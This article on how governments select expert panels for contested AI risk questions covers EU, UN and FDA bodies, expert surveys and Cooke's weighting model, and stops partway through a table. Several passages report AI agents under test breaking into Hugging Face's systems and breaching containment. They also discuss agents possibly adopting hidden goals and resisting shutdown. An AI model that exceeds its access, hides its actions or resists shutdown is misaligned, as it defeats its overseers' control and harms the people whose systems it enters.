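# Choosing expert panels for contested risk questions when the experts disagree deeply

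## What an assessment panel does and why its membership matters

An assessment panel is a group of experts whom a government or an international body appoints to judge what the evidence shows about a risk. Panels advise on whether a new drug is safe enough to sell, how far the climate will warm and, since 2023, how dangerous artificial intelligence may become. The members usually keep their ordinary jobs. They read existing research, argue about it, and then write a report or vote on a question from officials. Officials use panels because they must make decisions on technical matters they cannot judge themselves.

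Membership matters because the evidence on a contested risk rarely settles the question. Panel members have to decide which studies to trust, how far a laboratory result applies outside the laboratory, and how much to worry about what nobody has measured. Competent people make these choices differently, so two panels could read the same papers and reach different conclusions. Whoever picks the members therefore has some power over the answer, whether or not they want it.

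### How a panel differs from a forum, a regulator and a survey

On 1 June 2026 the European Union appointed a panel and a forum to help enforce the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, according to the European Commission's press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, requires them to serve in a personal capacity, speaking for no employer or country, and to be independent of the companies that provide AI systems. The Advisory Forum has 174 members, whom the Commission chose from more than 700 applicants across industry, civil society and academia.

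In a forum, interested parties speak for themselves. *Article 67* of the EU AI Act requires the Advisory Forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, and the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes one as representing its non-commercial views and the other, an executive at a Portuguese analytics company, its commercial views. It would make no sense to divide the Scientific Panel that way, because its members have signed a commitment to act in the public interest. Complaints about the Forum are therefore about how many seats each interest gets. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 representatives of non-profit organisations among the 174 members. ECNL, a civil society group with its own seat on the Forum, worries that the body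 could become one more lobbying channel for AI businesses.

A panel advises, unlike a regulator's board, which makes binding decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the final decision on every matter its advisory committees discuss. The EU panel can send a formal warning about a risk, legally called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on the most general AI models. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and may close it without taking any action.

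A survey of experts puts the same questions to many people separately and reports the distribution of their answers. It can reach thousands of people where a panel has dozens, but respondents never have to defend an answer to a colleague who disagrees. Panel members do, and they also have to agree on a text or record that they could not. A survey is better for finding out what a profession believes, while a panel is better suited to working out what a particular body of evidence supports.

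### The main bodies

Three international bodies now assess AI risk for governments. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, belongs to the United Nations. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and the panel must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

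The EU's AI Act Scientific Panel has the narrower job of advising the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission, the panel's duties include warning of systemic risks and advising on how to classify and test these models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews requested by the nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

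These three bodies share members. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Maksym Andriushchenko, Fredrik Heintz and Charlotte Stix sit on the EU panel and helped write the report. Agreement among the three bodies is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among three groups with no members in common.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the state of knowledge on climate change for its member governments, in cycles of six to seven years. Its scientists write the reports, and government delegates approve the summary line by line.

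The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, groups of outside experts who discuss drugs, vaccines and medical devices in public meetings and often vote. The votes and some of the members' financial interests are public, so researchers can study how the two relate. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviews 16 peer-reviewed articles from the past 20 years on conflicts of interest among people who took part in these committees.

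### From mandate to report

A panel begins with a mandate, which sets the question it must answer. The UN panel's mandate excludes military uses, so the panel could not cover autonomous weapons whoever its members were. At the IPCC, selected experts help set the mandate. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the IPCC's scientific leadership) nominate experts who draft an outline, and the member governments then agree on the scope. A topic that these experts leave out may never get a chapter or authors. De Pryck, who observed the IPCC's plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, argues that governments come to own the reports through this whole process, well before they approve the final text. Officials can also decide not to consult a panel at all. At the FDA, the director of a review division usually decides whether to consult a committee,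 and the advocacy group Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* counts 15 days of committee meetings in 2025, a fall of 63%.

The call for nominations comes next and determines who is available to be picked. The UN received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries through an open call. The IPCC works mainly from lists that governments, observer organisations and the Bureau draw up. Each method probably biases the pool. People who think a risk is grave have more reason to volunteer for a panel on it than people who think it is overblown. A government is likely to nominate experts it already knows. The FDA accepts nominations from anyone, including the candidates themselves, and FDA (2026) announced a nationwide recruitment drive in September to widen the range of views on its committees.

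The appointing body, the person or institution that makes the final choice, then screens the candidates for expertise and for interests. If it counts only technical papers on machine learning as expertise, the panel will have few economists or lawyers and less to offer on jobs or rights. When it screens for interests, it looks for conflicts of interest. An expert has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose from the panel's conclusion, whether or not this affects their judgement. Bias is a systematic lean in an expert's judgements, from whatever cause. A shareholder may judge a product fairly, while a professor with no shares may have spent thirty years defending one theory. A declaration of interests, a candidate's written list of ties, can reveal shareholdings but will not usually reveal bias.

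Screening for conflicts of interest may remove few people. GAO looked at 17 FDA committee meetings on opioids between 2018 and 2025. The agency invited an average of about 29 members to each, and members missed a meeting because of a conflict 15 times, or roughly 3 in every 100 invitations.

When choosing members, the appointing body has to consider the group as a whole. A panel is balanced when its mix of opinions, disciplines, countries or sexes matches the mix it is supposed to reflect. The published criteria for the UN and EU panels include expertise, geography and gender, but not a candidate's opinion on how dangerous AI is. The spread of opinion on each panel therefore depends on who happened to meet the other criteria, or on choices that the appointing body did not publish.

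A vote at the FDA in July 2026 shows how much an appointment may matter. The agency asked a committee whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs that are popular with followers of the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Three weeks earlier, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported that some of the experts due to sit on the committee promoted peptides. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported that the members narrowly backed wider use of four of the drugs, although substantive evidence of benefit and safety was lacking. This does not prove that the promoters decided the result, since other members might have voted the same way. But replacing a single member can reverse a close vote, such as a six-to-five split on either of the FDA's two opioid committees, which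 each have 11 core voting members by charter.

Panel members discuss the evidence, and the rules of procedure set how many of them must agree before the panel can act. On the EU panel, a qualified alert needs a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. A request that the Commission demand information from an AI company needs only a third, so 20 like-minded members can start one, though the AI Office may refuse it. The regulation gives access to the resulting information only to the rapporteur, who leads the task, and the other contributors, of whom there are normally two. The Commission picks these people in consultation with the chair, and the rest of the panel has to rely on their reading of documents it cannot check.

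The last step is the report, and panels differ in who can change what the members write. IPCC authors must answer comments from outside experts and governments over two rounds of review, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies. The UN does not review or approve its AI panel's findings. The panel's short thematic briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Lighter review makes the panel quick and protects it from governments, but it also leaves fewer people able to correct for a lopsided membership.

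### Why AI risk is hard for a panel

Qualified people disagree deeply about AI. A disagreement is deep when it persists after experts have seen the same evidence, because they differ on starting assumptions, what counts as evidence, or values. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the UN panel, in the press release for its first report, described governments as deciding amid "often conflicting sources of evidence and perspectives".

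In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which summarises the panel's brief on the breach, gives two readings of these facts. The default reading is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards are falling behind. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. People who hold the first view will want better security, while those who hold the second will doubt that security measures designed today can contain an agent that understands them. A fuller log of the break-in might not settle the disagreement, because the two groups differ over what to infer from such an event about later, more capable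 systems. A panel made up mostly of one group would probably have written a different brief.

People who know a lot about AI also tend to have industry ties, meaning jobs, shares, contracts, grants or other support that link them to a company whose products the panel assesses. Companies fund much of the research, and by Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main job at a large US technology firm. Companies also hold some of the most relevant facts. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that, after the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, the EU panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to say when their models had breached containment and what they had changed since. An employee might already have known some of the answers. An appointing body can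 exclude everyone with a tie and lose some of this knowledge, or admit them and have to ask whether they can judge their employer's products freely.

The outcomes that would show which experts are right about the most severe AI risks have mostly not happened. When a committee misjudges a drug, harm to patients can expose the mistake within a few years, but no comparable record exists for these risks. Even after the Hugging Face breach, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI neither predicted a severe loss of control nor took the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable. Its *Preliminary Report* warns that governments that wait until the science is settled may by then have lost the chance to prevent the harm. Without a track record to go by, the appointing body cannot pick the people who have been right about AI catastrophes before. It has to rely on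 publications, reputation and experience in neighbouring fields, and experts who disagree about the danger may also disagree about which of those should count.

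## How AI experts disagree about risk

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, run from about zero to 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, attributes the low figure to Yann LeCun and the high one to Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. This range doesn't show whether most experts' estimates fall somewhere in the middle or close to one end or the other.

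Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of some disaster. If their estimates run evenly from 2% to 38%, the average is 20% and several of them believe something close to it. If five say 1% and five say 39%, the average is still 20%, but nobody believes it. If a panel drawn from the first group leans slightly one way, its answer will change only slightly. With the second group, the answer depends on which camp has more seats, and a random draw often seats the camps unevenly. If an appointing body draws 11 members by lot from a profession split equally between the two camps, the panel will divide 8 to 3 or worse about 23% of the time. An appointing body that faces two camps therefore has to find out where candidates stand and decide whose spread of views the panel should mirror.

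### The evidence for two camps

Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. To qualify, they needed a year's postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. They then rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

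The table gives the first round of answers to seven of the statements. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
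| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

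Experts who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools and that we could always turn them off. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophes. Field concludes that experts cluster into two viewpoints: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

The correlations are too weak to establish that experts fall into two camps. They would also appear if experts ranged along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with most near the middle. Field counted two beliefs as linked when their correlation reached 0.25, which means one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Since 43% thought the risks overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have held both views. To demonstrate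 two camps, Field would have to show that answers cluster in two places with few in between, which averages and correlations cannot do.

Familiarity with safety research was low. Among academics, 30% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems pursue human values. For scalable oversight, or supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 63%. It was 70% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share of all respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Few industry professionals had encountered the more theoretical terms either. Safety researchers knew these terms better but knew somewhat less about ordinary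 machine learning.

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about AI safety, rather than the reverse. In the reading test, opinions moved slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance. This gives the unfamiliarity theory little support, although a text that takes under five minutes to read can cover only a little of the literature.

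### The evidence for a wide spread

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run from September to November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

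The experts considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and stayed above 10% for five with mitigations. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as skill at deception or weapons design, and it fell to 12% with mitigations.

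These averages hide a lot of disagreement. Saeri and colleagues found that experts' typical estimates of harm clustered around the middle level, "substantial", but that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the dangerous-capabilities figure. This interval shows how precisely they measured the average, but it can also be used to estimate the spread of individual answers. If about 100 of the 120 experts in that risk answered, the standard deviation was roughly 24 percentage points, which is more than the average. Nobody can answer below zero, so many experts must have given low figures and some very high ones. A few of those differences may not be real disagreements, since one expert may have had $100 billion of losses in mind and another a million deaths.

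The experts also disagreed about which dangers matter most. Saeri and colleagues asked all of them to pick the three risks that worried them most, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The experts don't seem to divide into two camps. A panel could therefore have a good mix of worried and relaxed members and still be lopsided, if all the worried ones had the same danger in mind.

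Experts are unsure of their own forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a large panel of AI experts, together with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separated two parts of the variation in the experts' forecasts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts

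The typical expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer results, from April and May. It defines AGI as affordable AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median was 2047. An expert whose own forecast has 26 years between the 25% and 75% points is not strongly committed to an early or late date. But these are forecasts of progress, and experts who are unsure about dates could still disagree sharply about the danger.

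The wording of the AGI question also calls for some caution, because it asks panelists what other panelists will say. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the panel after an error involving a question framed this way.

### Whether opinion follows employment

In Field's survey, industry professionals agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 versus 3.27). The published percentages are consistent with about 86 respondents, of whom roughly 57 were academics, 14 worked in industry and 8 were safety researchers. With groups this small, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.35 points, so the 0.30 gap is not evidence of a real difference. The gap between academics and safety researchers was 1.70, nearly four times what chance would typically produce for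 groups of those sizes. Respondents' views seem to have depended more on their subject than on their employer.

Even this comparison is rough, because some of Field's categories describe employers and others describe research subjects. A safety researcher at an AI company had to pick one label, probably safety. Most of the safety researchers also came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and people who join an AI safety fellowship are likely to take the risk seriously already.

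The Delphi study does not show whether experts' views differ by type of employer either, because Saeri and colleagues do not compare answers that way. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. The study's results by sector are about the industries AI is likely to harm, and the experts named information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable.

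*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) covers far more company employees. It compares US adults with the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. By 2030, 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery. Over half of the staff thought AI would by then be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now.

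People inside one AI company expect much faster progress than the public does, but the gap cannot show that working there changed their minds. People who expect fast progress have more reason to apply for a job at Anthropic. Staff also seem to get more out of AI. Among staff, 59% said it cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. Experts also differ from the public wherever they work. Pew Research Center (2025) found in surveys from 2024 that AI experts were far more positive about AI than the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's latest results, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

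To isolate the effect of employment, researchers would have to compare company staff with equally knowledgeable outsiders, or follow the same people as they join and leave companies. They would also have to ask how dangerous respondents think AI is, because someone who expects Nobel-level AI by 2030 may well be more frightened of it than someone who doesn't. Industry employees' high expectations could therefore make a panel more alarmed as easily as more reassured.

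The question matters because many AI researchers work for companies or with them. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had an industry co-author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from about 20% in the mid-2000s. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to companies. Industry ties are probably more common than these figures suggest, because counts of co-authors miss academics who have company funding but no industry co-author.

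### Why experts still disagree after seeing the same evidence

Most experts seem to change their views slowly in response to new evidence. In mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to forecast the size of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. When asked again nine months later, 74% were within one level of their first forecast. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from different starting assumptions. In the Delphi study, some experts saw reason to expect AI systems that pursue their own goals, citing AI's skill at deception, which one called "well demonstrated". Others replied that today's AI has no goals of its own and can only reflect human values.

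Experts can remain far apart even if they reason perfectly. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 1% chance that current training methods lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, and another thinks there is a 50% chance. Both accept that an event like the Hugging Face break-in is three times as likely if this is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by three. The first expert goes from 1% to about 3%, and the second from 50% to 75%. Both are now more concerned, but the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to 72.

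Experts also differ over what counts as evidence. Field borrows Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. Instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue similar subgoals such as avoiding shutdown, began as a theoretical argument. Some people find the argument sufficient, some want to see an AI system resist shutdown in a laboratory test, and others would call the test artificial and wait for a real incident. One of Field's respondents dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to any forecast that extends a trend line.

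Two experts may agree that AGI would be dangerous, but if one expects it in 2039 and the other in 2065, they will probably disagree about whether the danger is urgent. Forecasts also diverge as the time horizon lengthens. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median for each group was between 3 and 4 hours. When asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, experts said 2030, superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

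Part of this disagreement can be tested early. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Researchers can check those benchmark predictions within a year or so, long before they can check when high-level machine intelligence arrives.

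Some disputes are about values, and no test will settle them. One Delphi participant wanted to hold AI users more responsible for discrimination than the developers of general-purpose AI, and compared the developers to knife-makers. Others held developers mainly responsible because developers choose the design and the training data. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely about values, whereas who is exposed to a risk is largely a factual question. The severity scale also reflects value judgments, since it puts a million deaths on the same level as irreversible worldwide authoritarian rule. Saeri and colleagues concede that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

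A panel can commission better data on who is exposed, but its members can only set out the choice about responsibility. Researchers have also organised structured debates between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI to find out which of their disagreements will change.

### How recruitment shapes the result

A survey's organisers influence the result when they decide whom to invite. In Field's sample, where safety researchers were about 9% of respondents, the average score for the statement "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 3.13, which is slight agreement. If safety researchers had made up half the sample and each group had answered as before, the average would have been about 2.4, which is fairly clear disagreement, and neither mix is obviously the right one.

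The Delphi study's eligibility rule also favoured people who work on risk. Experts needed either two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI research lab, a safety organisation or a government AI agency, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 experts, 269 had at least two years' experience of AI risk work. Machine-learning researchers who think the danger too remote to study would have been less likely to qualify, although their view is one of those in dispute. Experts rated only the risks they knew, so some figures come from small, specialised groups. Only 34 experts said they knew about environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations.

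Who replies can also skew a survey's results. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Suppose that 30% of a profession is very worried about AI and that worried people are twice as likely to answer a survey about it. They will then make up 46% of the respondents. A larger survey would have the same bias if worried people were still twice as likely to answer.

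Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through direct invitations, referrals from participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. They could track only the first two channels, through which they invited 826 people, 163 of whom completed the survey. About 40% of the experts probably came through the form and the networks, where nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. Referrals can also skew the sample, because people tend to know colleagues who work on similar problems and often share their concerns. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who nominate themselves may be more worried about AI than experts in general.

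Appointing bodies recruit in similar ways, through open calls, nominations and personal contacts, and sometimes they reach the same people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's Scientific Panel, is a co-author of the Delphi study, and many of its co-authors took part as experts. If the Commission found that its panel's opinions closely matched the Delphi results, the panel might be representative of AI experts, or both groups might have come from the same circles.

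## Who counts as an expert on a risk that has not yet happened

Field's survey and the Delphi study had different entry requirements, so some people would count as experts in the first but not in the second. An appointing body has to decide who counts as an expert before it can ask whether its panel reflects what experts think. For a familiar hazard, it can look for people who have dealt with that hazard before, but nobody has dealt with an AI catastrophe.

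In *Experts*, a philosophy paper on whom laypeople should trust, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to find true answers to new questions in it. Under this definition, someone who is largely wrong about a field's main questions is not an expert in it, however learned. A body appointing a panel on AI catastrophe can't apply that test without already knowing how dangerous AI is. Goldman also allows a weaker definition, under which an expert knows the existing evidence thoroughly and knows how the leading researchers interpret it. This definition is more usable for choosing a panel because candidates from either side of a dispute can show that they have this knowledge.

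### Four tests of expertise

Degrees, posts and citation counts are easy to check, and they show that others in the field thought well of the candidate's training or research. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that those institutions consider fundamental. If a field has two schools of thought, an impressive CV may show only that members of one school approve of the candidate.

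Credentials are also weak evidence of whether someone can estimate an uncertain quantity well. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies that tested their experts on questions with checkable answers. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning that the true answers fell within their stated ranges about as often as the experts said they would.

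People can learn things at work that are never published in a journal. Someone who has spent two years testing advanced models, for example, has probably seen failures that nobody wrote up. But experience improves judgement most when people soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, and people who work on the risk of AI catastrophes don't get that feedback.

Peer nomination draws on what colleagues know about each other. But scientists judge a colleague's authority partly by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, a point Goldman takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In a divided field, each camp will therefore tend to nominate its own members, and the larger or better organised camp will nominate more.

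The remaining way to test candidates is for the appointing body to ask them questions whose answers are not yet known, then check later how accurate they were. The EU regulation requires members of the Scientific Panel to be able to work "accurately", but the European Commission did not include a test of accuracy in it.

### Goldman's problem

Officials who appoint a panel are usually laypeople, or what Goldman calls novices. Goldman considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinions on the subject firm enough to judge between them. He examines five kinds of evidence that might still give the novice good reason to trust one expert more than the other.

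**The experts' arguments.** Novices can rarely check the technical claims in an argument, but they can watch how well each expert answers objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. In a long-running dispute like the one over AI risk, both sides have also had years to prepare replies, so a debate is unlikely to produce a clear loser.

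**Agreement from other experts.** A second expert's support adds weight only if that expert would have been less likely to give it had the claim been false. Suppose an official thinks a claim is as likely true as false, and that each expert is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true. One endorsement raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. A second, independent one raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the second expert repeats the first one's opinion 80% of the time, whether or not it is true, the second endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the probability stays at 67%. To judge how much weight a majority adds in a divided field, the official therefore needs to know who learned their views from whom. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that relying on the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument. For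 example, a follower who chose a teacher carefully may provide some evidence that the teacher is good.

**Appraisals by third parties**, such as credentials and references, have the weakness already described, that the people who give them also belong to the divided field.

**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with non-profit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. Such evidence helps in choosing between two experts when only one has something to gain. It can't reveal a bias that a whole research community shares, such as a habit of overstating evidence to attract funding.

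Goldman thinks a specialist's track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to check. A specialist who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. A prediction of an AI catastrophe could be confirmed this way only if the catastrophe happened, which is what the panel exists to prevent. As a partial remedy, Goldman suggests that people with proven records can vouch for others, though a record in one subject may not qualify them to judge another.

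When a field is evenly split, officials choosing a panel probably can't use any of this to work out which side is right. But unlike jurors, they don't have to choose a side. They can appoint people from both sides and give different questions to different people.

### Which questions each candidate can answer

Suppose a panel has to estimate how likely AI agents are to escape human control and cause a disaster in the next five years. That question contains several others, about what the agents can do, how safeguards fail, how much damage would follow and how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, reports a shortage of experts who know both AI development and the areas where the harm would occur. A panel will therefore usually need several people to cover both.

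A machine-learning pioneer with no training in risk analysis can explain how training shapes an agent's behaviour and whether a proposed safeguard could work. The pioneer's estimate of the chance of disaster deserves less deference, because that chance also depends on how companies respond to warnings and how well hospitals or power grids withstand attacks.

A risk analyst who has never trained an AI model can break a disaster into steps and check that the probabilities are consistent. If a disaster requires five safeguards to fail and each has a 50% chance of failing, the overall chance is about 3% when the failures are independent, but 50% when a shared weakness means all five always fail together. The analyst can show how much the estimate depends on whether the safeguards share a weakness, but needs someone who has trained models to judge whether one is plausible.

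A forecaster with a good short-term record can turn a vague worry into a question with a date and a threshold, and can estimate what will happen over the next year or two. Forecasters can also test other people's reasoning. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses superforecasters to probe the subject experts' reasons during the discussion.

An ethicist can show where a technical scale, such as the Delphi study's severity scale, contains an unstated value judgement, and can explain what follows from weighing the harms differently. Ethicists have no special knowledge of how likely an escape is.

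Someone from an affected community, such as a person whose benefits an automated system wrongly stopped, can describe harms that official statistics miss and say whether the appeals process works in practice. This knowledge is very useful to a panel on AI in public services but much less useful to one on loss of control over AI. One person's experience can't show how common a harm is. If the appointing body mainly wants this person to defend the community's interests, a forum is more suitable than the panel.

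### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to test experts and give the better ones more influence. Analysts have used this method, called the classical model of structured expert judgement, on questions about nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) and *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) describe the procedure.

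The analyst first writes seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, the expert gives three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The experts answer the panel's real questions in the same form.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, and over many questions the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If *p* stands for these expected shares, *s* for the actual shares and *N* for the number of seed questions, the mismatch is

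*r* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. The standard calculation uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scores range from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. The information score for each question is the sum over the bins of *p* ln(*p*/*g*), where *g* is the fraction of the plausible range that the bin covers. Narrower ranges generally score higher. The analyst averages the scores over all the questions.

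An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if their calibration falls below a cut-off. The cut-off is there so that experts get the best score in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

Take three invented experts who answer ten seed questions about percentages. Each gives ranges of roughly the same shape every time.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Typical low, middle, high | Information | Product | Weight |
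|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 45, 50, 55 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

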